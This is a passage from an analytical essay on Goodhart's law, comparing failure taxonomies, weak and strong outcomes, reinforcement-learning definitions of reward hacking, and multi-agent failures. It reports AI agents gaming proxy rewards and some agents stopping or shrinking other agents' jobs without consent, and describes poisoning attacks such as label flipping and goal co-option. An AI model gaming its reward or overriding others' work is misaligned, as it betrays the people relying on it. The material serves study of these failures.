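A critic of the 2017 post objected that it mixed two or three statistical definitions with one about agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories exclude one another or cover everything. The critic later accepted the mixture, since Goodhart's law seemed too varied for any single formalism and a mixed list might be the best anyone could realistically do.

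The objection seems right, but the concession grants more than necessary. A furniture shop that sorted its tables into oak, pine and second-hand would have the same problem, because second-hand tables are also made of something. The shop can record the wood and the previous ownership separately, without needing a single formalism for furniture. Likewise, we can ask separately how a failure happened and whose actions produced it. The applicant's use of stolen answers is then a causal failure that an agent produced, and the company's useless coaching is a causal failure that the regulator produced.

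This removes the overlap between adversarial failure and the other three categories, but causal and extremal failure still overlap in the windmill and wireheading cases, where the regulator or the system itself does the damage.

### Four tests

The definitions are easier to compare if we turn each into a question about what would have happened otherwise. The test for causal failure is Garrabrant's, and the tests for the other three categories follow from their definitions in a similar way.

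| Category | Test |
|---|---|
| Causal | Would the loss disappear if the regulator had picked a case with a high proxy value instead of raising the proxy? |
| Extremal | Would it disappear if the proxy had stayed within the range that people had already observed? |
| Adversarial | Would it disappear if the other agents had behaved as they did before? |
| Regressional | How much error is left after the other three tests? |

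More than one category can apply to the same case. In one of Manheim's examples, groups of fishers in different regions together cause a fish population to collapse. In a variation on that example, an authority manages many lakes and wants to know how much fish each can supply year after year (G). It uses this year's catch (M) as a proxy. The lake with the highest catch yielded 90 tonnes, so the authority counts on 90 tonnes a year from it. Part of that catch was luck, and the lake can supply only 86 tonnes a year.

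The authority then provides better nets, which add 10 tonnes to the next catch. The fishers learn that the authority will renew licences for those who land the most, so they start fishing at night as well, which adds another 10. The catch reaches 106 tonnes. Nobody has ever taken more than 100 tonnes from this lake in a year. The lake can recover from one year at that level, but above 100 tonnes too few fish survive to breed. Its long-run supply drops by 20 tonnes to 66, 24 less than the authority was counting on.

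Without the new nets, the catch would have been 96 tonnes and the lake would have recovered, so the causal test accounts for 20 tonnes of the loss. The catch would also have been 96 tonnes without the night fishing, so the adversarial test accounts for 20 tonnes. The lake would also have recovered if the authority had ended the season at 100 tonnes, so the extremal test accounts for 20 tonnes. Adding the 4 tonnes due to luck gives a total of 64 tonnes, but the authority lost only 24.

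To avoid double-counting tonnes, we can apply the tests in sequence and credit each one only with the tonnes it adds to the total from earlier tests. The amount credited to each test then depends on the order.

| First test | Causal | Extremal | Adversarial | Regressional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a lake but leave the nets alone | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Keep the catch within 100 tonnes | 0 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
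| Hold the fishers' behaviour fixed | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4 |

Each row is a correct calculation about the same lake, so three people could agree on every fact and still put the case in three different categories.

Statisticians have met this problem in other settings. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) study how to divide the change in a quantity, such as a retailer's average stock level, among the mechanisms that produced it. A natural method is to replace the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and measure how much each replacement changes the quantity. But the results depend on the order of replacement, so they warn that the method is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". To address this, they use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each mechanism's contribution over every possible order.

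For the lake, each of the three tests comes first in two of the six possible orders, so the rule assigns about 6.7 tonnes to each. This division among the categories is fair, but it could lead the authority to think that leaving out the nets would have saved only 6.7 tonnes, when it would have saved 20.

The tests can also miss a cause. Suppose the nets and the night fishing each add 20 tonnes instead of 10, so the catch is 126. Removing either one leaves a catch of 106, and the lake still fails to recover. Someone who applies the causal and adversarial tests separately will conclude that neither the nets nor the fishers made any difference, even though removing both would have prevented the 20-tonne loss.

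### Categories of cases or components of a failure?

The four failure modes overlap when used as categories of cases. Nearly every case belongs under regressional failure, adversarial failure overlaps with each of the other three, and causal and extremal failure can each fully account for the same loss.

The four names work better as labels for components that can each contribute to a single failure, and the lake case has all four. Calling a case "extremal" then makes sense only as shorthand, when staying within the observed range would have prevented most of the loss and the other changes would not have.

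Researchers already analyse some failures in this way. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) examines a model that predicted whether people had jobs. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where its data came from, but only 61% of the time in Maryland. This isn't a Goodhart failure, because nobody was optimizing a proxy, but two of the three possible explanations resemble the ones above. Maryland may have had more people of a kind whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia. Similar people may have had different chances of being employed in the two states. Or Maryland may have had people of a kind that was rare or absent in the West Virginia data. The paper's method splits the drop in accuracy into a term for each explanation, and measures the effect of different employment chances only on people whose characteristics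 are common in both states.

This split is also partly arbitrary. Cai and colleagues admit that the division between the two terms for a changed population "may not necessarily be meaningful", and suggest treating them as similar in practice. They still find the method useful because the components have different remedies. If Maryland simply has more of the difficult cases, the developers can give more weight to similar people in the West Virginia data. If the relationship has changed, they may need new data from Maryland or additional facts about each person.

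Components can be useful in this way without adding up neatly. The fishing authority cannot say how many of its 20 tonnes were "really" causal, but it can list the changes that would each have saved the lake and choose among them by cost.

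## When does over-optimizing a proxy merely stop helping, and when does it do harm?

The four categories describe how a proxy fails, but a regulator also wants to know how bad the result will be. The company that hired by test score still got better employees than it would have by hiring at random, while the fishing authority lost almost a quarter of its lake's supply. Goodhart effects can also be classified, regardless of mechanism, by what happens to the goal, G, as the regulator demands higher and higher values of the proxy, M.

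### Weak and strong laws

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the proxy M as the goal G plus an error, which in most of their cases is independent of G. They keep only the options with the highest M and calculate the correlation between M and G within that group. If this correlation approaches zero as selection gets stricter, they call Goodhart's law weak, because raising M further is useless. If it turns negative, they call the law strong, because raising M further is harmful.

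Which law applies depends on how rare large errors are. Suppose G is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. In one version, the errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1. In the other, they follow a power law with a minimum of 0.05, where an error exceeds x with probability (0.05/x)^2.5. The two proxies look equally good in ordinary data, with correlations between M and G of 0.94 and 0.97.

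| Threshold for M | Average G, exponential errors | Average G, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

To pass a threshold of 10, an option with a G of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and an option with a G of 0 needs an error of at least 10. With exponential errors, the first is about 22,000 times as likely as the second, so nearly everything that passes has a high G. With power-law errors, the first is only 1.3 times as likely, so the options that pass are close to a random sample.

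The power law also makes the correlation negative. Among options that pass a threshold of 2, those with a G of 1 have an average M of about 2.7, and those with a G of 0 have an average M of about 3.3. Options with a lower G need a larger error to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error has to be, the further it tends to exceed the minimum needed.

This damage has a limit. When the error is independent of G, selecting on M never gives a worse average G than choosing at random, a result that Thomas and Kwa's *When is Goodhart Catastrophic?* leaves for readers to prove. An option with a higher G needs a smaller error to pass, so it is at least as likely to pass as one with a lower G. "Catastrophic" in their title means that G falls back to its unselected average, as it nearly does in the last row of the table. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds a similar limit for language models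 trained on human feedback. When the reward errors are heavy-tailed, some models score extremely well but are no more useful than the original model.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the limit disappears when the error can depend on G. In their worst case, the errors average zero and have the same variance whatever G is, but very large errors are slightly more likely when G is very low. Strict selection favors options with very large errors, which tend to be the worst options, so the average G of the selected options falls without limit.

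They also suggest, based on the power-law case, that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between M and G. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping nearly half the options, and safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This seems much too cautious as a general rule. It would leave no room for selection with the hiring test, whose correlation is 0.71, although hiring the top tenth raised average performance from 50 to 62. Even in the power-law example above, the rule's limit is the top 26%, where the average G is 0.86, but average G keeps rising to 0.94 at about the top 6%.

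Harm can also start much later than the rule suggests. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the goal also follows a power law, but with a thinner tail than the error, and a strong effect appears only when the regulator selects about one option in four million. In another case, their numerical results show the average G rising, falling and then rising to a new high, though they warn that these calculations may be unreliable. If the calculations are right, a regulator who sees the goal falling cannot conclude that it will keep falling.

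### Four outcomes

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and distinguishes four outcomes. Its definitions describe the options with M above a threshold m, as m approaches its highest possible value.

| Outcome | Average G in the group | Correlation of G and M in the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approaches the highest possible G | Positive for every m beyond some point |
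| Benign | Approaches the highest possible G | Approaches zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of the highest possible G | No condition |
| Strong | Approaches the lowest possible G | No condition |

The benign outcome, in which G keeps rising while its correlation with M weakens, is new, and it occurs with bell curves. Suppose G and the discrepancy, M minus G, are independent bell curves centred on zero, each with a variance of 1. The correlation between M and G across all options is then 0.71. Among options where M exceeds a high threshold m, the average G is about m/2, which rises without limit as m increases, while the correlation falls roughly as 1.41/m. The exact average G is 2.2 when m is 4 and 5.1 when m is 10, and the correlation falls from 0.27 to 0.13.

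As in the hiring example, the correlation falls because selection narrows the range of M. The tail of a bell curve thins out so fast that nearly every option with M above 10 is only just above 10, and such small differences in M explain very little of the variation in G.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow the goal and the discrepancy to be correlated. If G has variance a, the discrepancy has variance b, and their covariance is c, then for large m:

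E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The paper's lemma assumes that G has a larger variance than the discrepancy. In the example above both variances are 1, yet the result still holds. The numerator, a + c, is the covariance of G and M, and the denominator is the variance of M, so the average G rises without limit as m grows whenever that covariance is positive. The paper's condition is sufficient for a positive covariance but not necessary. For example, if G has variance 1, the discrepancy has variance 9, and c is 0, the average G is still about m/10.

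If the variances are 1 and 4 and c is −1.5, the average G when M = m is about −m/4, so optimizing M drives the goal down without limit. This proxy is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, so a regulator with ordinary data would know not to use it.

Their other case is more worrying because M would look like a good proxy in ordinary data. G is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and options with a low G tend to have large discrepancies. For one choice of the paper's parameters, the discrepancy is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability exp(−G(x³ − 1)). The correlation between M and G across all options is then about 0.65, not far below the hiring test's.

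| Threshold for M | Share of options that pass | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 1 |
| 5 | 1 in 36 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 890 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 1 in 3,400 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.001 |

An option can have a high M because its G is high or because its discrepancy is large. At a threshold of 5, a high G is the more likely reason, since about 1 option in 55 has a G above 4 and 1 in 125 has a discrepancy above 5. At a threshold of 20, a large discrepancy is far more likely, since 1 option in 8,000 has a discrepancy above 20 and only 1 in 180 million has a G above 19. Almost all the options with a discrepancy above 20 have a G close to 0, the lowest possible value.

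Heavier tails are not always worse. In this example, the average G falls as 1/m³ at high thresholds. Replacing x³ with x² in the formula gives the discrepancy a heavier tail, but the average G then falls only as 1/m². When large discrepancies are rarer, an option needs an even lower G to have a large discrepancy.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* cites both papers in arguing that the strong outcome is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. It reasons that developers cannot write down what they want, so they cannot know how the discrepancy behaves at the extremes, and that the discrepancy can grow in any of the many respects the proxy leaves out. Not knowing how the discrepancy behaves is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make one outcome more likely than another. The mathematical results don't settle the matter either, because a heavy-tailed error that is independent of the goal only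 returns G to its unselected average. The argument for serious harm therefore depends on large discrepancies going together with bad outcomes. That may well be true of AI systems, but it needs separate evidence.

### Are the four outcomes a partition?

The definitions overlap in two places. In the bell-curve case with variances of 1, the correlation approaches zero but is positive at every threshold, so it satisfies both "none" and "benign". Every "strong" case is also "weak", because an average G that approaches the lowest possible value must stay below some level short of the highest.

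The four definitions also leave gaps. Suppose every option with an M above 90 has the highest possible G. This is the best outcome for a regulator, but it counts as neither "none" nor "benign", because G doesn't vary within that group and so has no correlation with M. Or suppose M follows a bell curve and G switches between 0 and 1 each time M passes a whole number. As the cutoff for M rises, the average G above it keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, and none of the definitions applies.

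These faults are easy to repair. "None" could require the correlation to stay above some fixed positive number, "benign" could cover every other case in which G approaches its highest value, and "weak" could cover whatever remains after removing the strong cases. Categories defined in symbols can still overlap or leave gaps, but a reader can find those overlaps and gaps with certainty, which is much harder with a phrase like "old relationships no longer hold".

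The repaired version would still group very different cases together. In the first table of this section, the average G stays at 0.90 with exponential errors and falls from 0.94 to about 0.5 with power-law errors. Both cases are weak by the 2025 definitions, because 0.5 is not the lowest possible G. The second is strong by the 2024 definitions, because its correlation turns negative. The circle example from earlier is also only weak in the 2025 sense, because the average G falls from 2.7 to 0 but the circle allows values down to −5. Someone deciding whether to stop optimizing mainly needs to know whether G is falling, so "strong" below means that further optimization lowers the average G.

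### Is regressional Goodhart a Goodhart effect?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart at all, because selecting on the proxy doesn't make it a worse measure. If seven-foot basketball players are better on average than shorter ones, then height was a decent but imperfect guide to ability before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a guide among the tallest players. It describes what remains as the obvious point that people who can't measure something perfectly won't optimize it perfectly. It favors either dropping the category or keeping the word "Goodhart" for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect proxy.

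The critique notes that the correlation usually does fall when the range of a variable is restricted, but doubts that Garrabrant had this in mind. That doubt may be right, but this fall is what happens in the benign outcome, which counts as a Goodhart effect under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. In practice, if a company uses a test with bell-curve errors to narrow its applicants to a few with extremely high scores, the test still works for finding that shortlist, but the remaining differences in score are almost useless for ranking the people on it.

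The critique is right that the rule connecting height to ability has not changed, and that nothing has gone wrong from the team's point of view. But it relies on a higher proxy value always going with a higher average goal value. Heavy-tailed independent errors can break that assumption, as in the power-law example, without any new regime, intervention or adversary. Dropping the regressional category would leave the taxonomy with no category for those cases.

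The benign outcome also makes correlation an unreliable warning sign. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on AI models for legal reasoning, proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent outputs. It treats a value near 1 as healthy and a drift towards zero as a sign of Goodharting. But if the recent outputs all have similarly high proxy rewards, the correlation can fall towards zero while the true reward keeps rising.

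The paper's second measure, the regret gap, avoids this problem. It uses an early phase of training to estimate how much the proxy reward normally rises for each unit of true reward, then compares the total gains in the two with that ratio taken into account. In the bell-curve case, M rises by about 2 for every 1 that G rises, however high the threshold, so the gap would stay near zero. Both measures require knowing the true reward for at least a sample of outputs.

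### Two definitions from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trying to maximize a numerical reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

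Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the owner's values form a hackable pair, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms and the owner ranks them the other way. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the owner never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

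That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic 90% of the time. This earns 0.9 from the second proxy and is worth 1.9 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, so the two rewards now rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomized policy is available, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't avoid this problem. With a finite list of policies, however, any reward can be paired with another that ranks them differently but is still unhackable.

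Whether a proxy is hackable depends on what the optimizer can choose. If the company can choose only a pass mark, and the errors follow a bell curve, a higher pass mark always raises both average score and average performance, so the test is unhackable. If the company can pick individuals, the test is hackable, because some applicant will have a higher score and lower ability than another. If the errors follow a power law, the test is hackable even if the company can choose only a pass mark.

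Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks just two policies in the wrong order, even if no training process would ever move from one to the other. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it doesn't matter that the dishwashing reward would undervalue that. A hackable proxy is therefore one that could do harm, and nearly all proxies are hackable in this sense.

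In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) instead study how the true reward changes as the proxy is optimized. They define Goodharting as when optimizing the proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They rescale the true reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, and measure the drop from its peak to its value when the proxy is fully optimized.

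Their explanation is geometric. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so the possible policies form a region with flat walls, and each reward is a direction in that region. Suppose, for simplicity, that two numbers x and y, each between −1 and 1, describe a policy. The proxy is 2x + y and the true reward is 2x − y. Starting from (0, 0), the fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase x twice as fast as y. The policy reaches the wall at (1, 0.5), where the true reward has risen to 1.5. Since x can't increase further, the optimizer raises y until the policy reaches (1, 1). This raises the proxy from 2.5 to 3 but lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 1. Since the true reward can range from −3 to 3, the rescaled drop is about 0.08.

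In small simulated environments such as grids and trees, Karwowski and colleagues found a drop in true reward in 19.3% of their experiments. This share depends on how they generated the rewards. They mixed a random true reward with a second random reward in different proportions, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often real training runs go wrong. The experiments do show that a pair of rewards can be hackable without the optimizer ever doing harm.

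The two definitions can classify the same case differently. In the change of regime described earlier, G drops from 10 to 6 at a boundary and then climbs to 16. The proxy is hackable because a policy just below the boundary is better than one just above it. But the measured drop is zero because G ends at its peak. Neither definition counts a goal that simply stops improving as a failure.

Whether over-optimizing a proxy does harm depends on the agent's capabilities as well as on the proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy reward does worse than one following an uninformed policy, unless specifying the proxy takes an astronomical amount of information. It also proves a result it calls Goldilocks' Law: however little information the designers can supply, some proxy improves on present performance,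 provided that the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This offers designers only limited reassurance, because the result doesn't identify which proxy that is.

### Mechanisms and outcomes

Each of the four mechanisms can produce any of three outcomes, as the following table shows. Most of the examples come from earlier in the discussion.

| Mechanism | Goal keeps improving | Goal stops improving | Goal gets worse |
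|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Bell-curve errors: average G is about m/2 | Exponential errors, G at most 1: average G stays at 0.90 | Power-law errors, G at most 1: average G falls from 0.94 towards 0.5 |
| Extremal | G drops by 4 at a boundary, then rises with M again | G equals M up to 10 and stays at 10 afterwards | G = M − 0.05M²: G falls once M passes 10 |
| Causal | Stronger wind speeds up both the windmill and the boats | A motor turns the windmill | High-heeled shoes make basketball players taller but slower |
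| Adversarial | A few applicants buy answers, but high scorers are still better on average | Every applicant crams until they score 95 | A contractor disguises a bad road design as a good one |

A regulator therefore can't predict which outcome to expect from the mechanism alone, or infer the mechanism from a decline in the goal. But the mechanism does affect how bad the worst outcome can be. A regressional failure with independent errors can waste all the effort of selection, but it cannot leave the regulator worse off than choosing at random. The other three kinds of failure have no such limit. In the extremal example, G is negative once M passes 20. The team in high heels would have done better in ordinary shoes, and the story of the cobra bounty ends with more cobras than there were before the bounty.

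A regulator may also take a while to learn whether over-optimizing a proxy has merely stopped helping or has done harm. Manheim warns in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that the perverse effects of a small causal mistake can be extremely bad and may become obvious only after long delays. Until then, the goal can appear to keep improving even when it is about to get worse.

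## What happens when several parties optimize at once?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is far broader than the other three, and tentatively suggests dividing it by how a regulator can get an agent's incentives wrong. A reward can be right overall but push the agent the wrong way in some cases. Suppose people who earn up to $50,000 pay 10% of their income in tax, and people who earn more pay 15% of all of it. Someone who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, but someone who earns $51,000 keeps only $43,350, so a worker near the threshold has a reason to turn down a small raise. A regulator can also reward a report that the agent can falsify. Executives at the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose bonuses depended on reported earnings, inflated the company's earnings statements.

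Garrabrant's original model had a single agent whose goal differed from the regulator's. Two later taxonomies, one by Manheim and Garrabrant and one by Manheim alone, divide such cases into finer categories.

### The 2018 subtypes

Manheim and Garrabrant call an adversarial failure a cobra effect if the regulator has given the agent an incentive, and adversarial misalignment if it has not. In adversarial misalignment, an agent with its own goals selects among the options, knowing that the regulator will later select among them by the metric.

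They name their model of misalignment after Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's warning that using a social indicator to make decisions tends to corrupt it. With R for the regulator and A for the agent, the model is:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

The city that scores road designs can serve as the regulator. G_R is a design's quality, X is the part of its score unrelated to quality, such as credit for a polished presentation, and G_A is the contractor's profit. Suppose all three follow independent bell curves with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a design that scores 4 ordinarily has an expected quality of 2.

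The contractor drafts many designs and submits the ones with the highest product of profit and presentation. One of these has 3 for both, and another has −3 for both. Each product is 9, so the contractor's metric rates the lucrative design and the ruinous one equally. But the city will usually reject the ruinous design, because its poor presentation lowers its score. If the lucrative design scores 4, its quality is only 1, half of what the city would expect.

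Profit and the contractor's metric are uncorrelated across all possible designs, but among designs that score 4 their correlation is about 0.94. Manheim later called the agent's choice of metric "purely parasitic" because it is useful only after the regulator has selected. The 2018 paper states that the correlation starts at zero whatever the average of X, which is a small mistake, because profit and the contractor's metric are correlated from the start if presentation adds to the typical score.

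In a cobra effect, the regulator's incentive adds the metric to the agent's goal, which becomes G_A + M_R. In the normal version, the agent changes a cause of the metric that the regulator ignored, perhaps because it had never varied. In the story behind the name, this cause is the number of cobras people breed, which was zero before the bounty. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects. For example, a recruitment agency that earns more for candidates with higher test scores might test thousands of people and send the company the top few, who will tend to be the luckiest.

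Misalignment and cobra effects are hard to tell apart in practice. The contractor wanted money before the city had a scoring system, which suggests misalignment. But the city also created an incentive by paying whoever gets the highest score, which suggests a cobra effect.

### The cobra story

Manheim and Garrabrant rightly call the cobra episode "supposed". The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) notes that there is little historical evidence for the story, which is usually set in colonial Delhi.

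According to Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, the government of Madras began paying two annas for each venomous snake in 1872. People brought in 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. The government then halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper reported an allegation that people were breeding snakes, but doubted it because there was so much wild land on which to catch them.

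In 1887 the Bombay government asked local naturalists whether people were breeding venomous snakes for the reward, and the naturalists called it highly improbable. They thought the rumour came from people who found snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and would earn the reward. The naturalists approved of this practice. Each payment still meant one fewer venomous snake, so it isn't a Goodhart failure.

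The Society also quotes Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official who dismissed the breeding objection in 1891. His opinion is weaker evidence than the naturalists' because he wanted more rewards offered. The Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution, but most of its sources concern Madras, Bombay and Bengal, so they don't rule out breeding in Delhi. The model of the cobra effect is still coherent, but the story shouldn't count as evidence that such failures happen.

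### Accidental steering

Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics*, a 2019 journal article, replaces the 2018 subtypes with five modes. A multi-agent failure, which doesn't require anyone to be hostile, occurs when an agent that could do well in some circumstances harms its own outcome because of what other agents do.

Accidental steering occurs when several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, causing a failure that a single optimizer could also have caused. Manheim gives two toy models. Group over-optimization uses the reversing metric described earlier, but several agents together push it past the threshold. In the catastrophic threshold model, each agent sees only its own contribution. The goal equals the total contribution up to the threshold and, leaving out a constant, the negative of that total beyond it. If the threshold is 10 and three agents each add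 4, the total of 12 passes the threshold without any of them seeing it.

| Agents who act | Combined metric | G, group over-optimization | G, catastrophic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Three | 12 | −2 | −12 |

Any two of the agents could have acted safely. The last one to act did the same thing as the others, and each would have seen its own metric rise by 4 as usual.

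Manheim's example is the overfishing mentioned earlier, where the fishers in each region can see only their own catch.

He also cites two automated sellers on Amazon. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a colleague tried to buy an out-of-print biology book and found two new copies for sale at more than $1.7 million each. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. Some hours later, the other reset its price to 1.270589 times the new figure. These rules raised the price by about 27% a day, so it could have climbed from $135 to its peak of $23.7 million in about 51 days. The day after the peak, the first seller cut its price to $106.23.

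Either rule is harmless if the rival's price is fixed. Eisen guesses that the cheaper seller had the book and wanted to price it just below the competition. The more expensive seller probably did not have it and planned to buy the other copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a margin.

This case has no threshold, since the price grew by the same percentage each day, but it fits the definition of accidental steering. Each program kept achieving its proxy, which was a set position relative to the other's price. That position may help win a profitable sale at $100, but not at $23 million. The failure is therefore extremal, although neither seller would have reached such prices alone.

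### Coordination failure

In a coordination failure, agents clash even though their goals may be compatible. In Manheim's model, agents divide a fixed resource in proportion to their bids, and then need money to use their shares. Suppose two laboratories have $10 million each. If both bid $1 million, each gets half the resource and has $9 million left for research. If both bid $6 million, each still gets half but has only $4 million left. Manheim argues this can happen even when the agents have identical goals, and gives the example of scientists who spend their time applying for grants.

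This model contains a resource, bids, spending and goals, but no proxy that stands in for a goal. A commenter on *Multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, Manheim's companion post, similarly argued that overfishing would still be a problem if everyone knew exactly what would happen. For example, suppose three groups fish the same lake, and each extra tonne earns the group that lands it $1,000 but later costs every group $500. Landing a tonne makes a group $500 better off whatever the others do. But if all three land 10 extra tonnes, each earns $10,000 and loses $15,000, even though none of them misunderstood the lake or mistook a proxy for a goal.

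Overfishing can therefore be two different failures. If the fishers judge the health of the whole fish population by their local catch, they are relying on a proxy that fails beyond a threshold. If they understand the situation and overfish anyway, their individual interests conflict with the group's, which economists call a tragedy of the commons. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, only the first case is a Goodhart effect. Manheim concedes that real fishers are typically selfish, which makes the second case more common.

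Coordination can also fail when nobody gains from the failure. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 GPT agents chose between routes. When an added sentence warned them that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Unlike the fishers, who had a reason to keep fishing, these agents seem to have mispredicted one another.

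*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates this problem more precisely. Each group of nine agents could complete at most eight jobs. With a model called Sol, groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs when the agents' instructions contained no number, 5.12 when all nine received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. The agents requested the more popular option almost equally often with shared and different numbers (160 and 158 times out of 216), but those requests were spread differently across the groups. Agents that reason alike from identical information tend to make the same choice, even when different choices would be better for the group.

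*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one of its four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent achieved 64%. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

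These results fit Manheim's definition of coordination failure better than his model of it. In the model, agents waste money competing for the resource, but many agents in the Sonnet 5 teams did nothing. The share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents from the GPT and Qwen families did clash, stopping or shrinking other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. The runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a clash between agents is not always a failure for the group.

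In another setting, personal assistants had to place a joint order or booking, and one user made a special request. The request was sent to the agent that placed the order at least 94% of the time, but that agent had it in view when ordering at most 67% of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that agents must read their messages before ordering, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. Late reading seems to explain much of this failure, and it involves no proxy. Nobody in the experiment had adopted each user's instructions as a proxy for the welfare of the group, although we could call them one.

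### Exploiting another optimizer

In Manheim's other three modes, an opponent exploits a victim. The road contractor could do this by designing a road to suit quirks in the city's scoring system (adversarial optimization), giving the city false data about the materials (input spoofing), or hacking the city's computer to change the scoring formula (goal co-option).

**Adversarial optimization** relies on the victim's incomplete model of how the opponent can influence the system. The opponent looks for cases where that model performs badly. In one toy model, the victim wants a high value of x and the opponent wants a low one. Both see a noisy reading of x, but only the opponent knows how noisy it is. With the same bell curves as in the health-programme example, a reading of 4 normally implies an expected x of 2. It implies 0.4 if the opponent, without falsifying anything, arranges for the victim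 to see only readings whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. Manheim's examples include traders who make genuine trades to start a price movement, then profit from the people who follow it.

**Input spoofing and filtering** corrupts the evidence the victim learns from. In the model, the victim uses public data to predict which actions will succeed, and the opponent creates false data or hides true data. A restaurant with six one-star and six five-star reviews averages three stars. Its owner could raise the average to four by posting twelve fake five-star reviews, or by persuading four unhappy customers to delete their one-star reviews. Manheim's financial example is a trader who places orders and quickly cancels them to give a false impression of demand.

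**Goal co-option** requires the opponent to control a system the victim runs on or relies on. The opponent can then rewrite the victim's reward function, intercept its output, or alter the data and labels used to train it. Manheim cites research on "label flipping", in which an attacker severely damages a classifier's performance by changing a limited number of training labels.

The energy company Enron shows how these modes can mix. Some electricity grids set output and prices with an optimization program whose criteria are public. Manheim writes that a power plant's owner can raise prices by choosing when to shut it for maintenance, "as occurred (legally) in the case of Enron". This would be adversarial optimization, because the program assumes that maintenance happens for technical reasons.

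The word "legally" is doubtful. The Los Angeles Times' *Tapes Reveal Enron's Power Plant Rigging* describes transcripts in which an Enron trader asks an employee at a Las Vegas plant to invent a reason to shut down. The plant closed for several hours the next day, 17 January 2001, when California was having rolling blackouts and a federal order required suppliers to make power available. Three Enron traders pleaded guilty to fraud charges related to market manipulation in California.

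*Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), a staff report from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), concluded that many trading strategies used by Enron and other companies broke anti-gaming rules, and that the manipulation would not have succeeded without flaws in the market's design. But FERC's investigation did not cover the withholding of power plants, so it doesn't settle whether the maintenance tactic was legal.

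The Las Vegas shutdown is also hard to assign to one mode. The plant did stop, so supply actually fell, as in adversarial optimization, but the reason given was invented, as in input spoofing. A 1998 Enron memo in the same report is a clearer case of spoofing. It proposed telling the grid operator that Enron would correct an imbalance when Enron intended to do nothing.

### Is the list of five complete?

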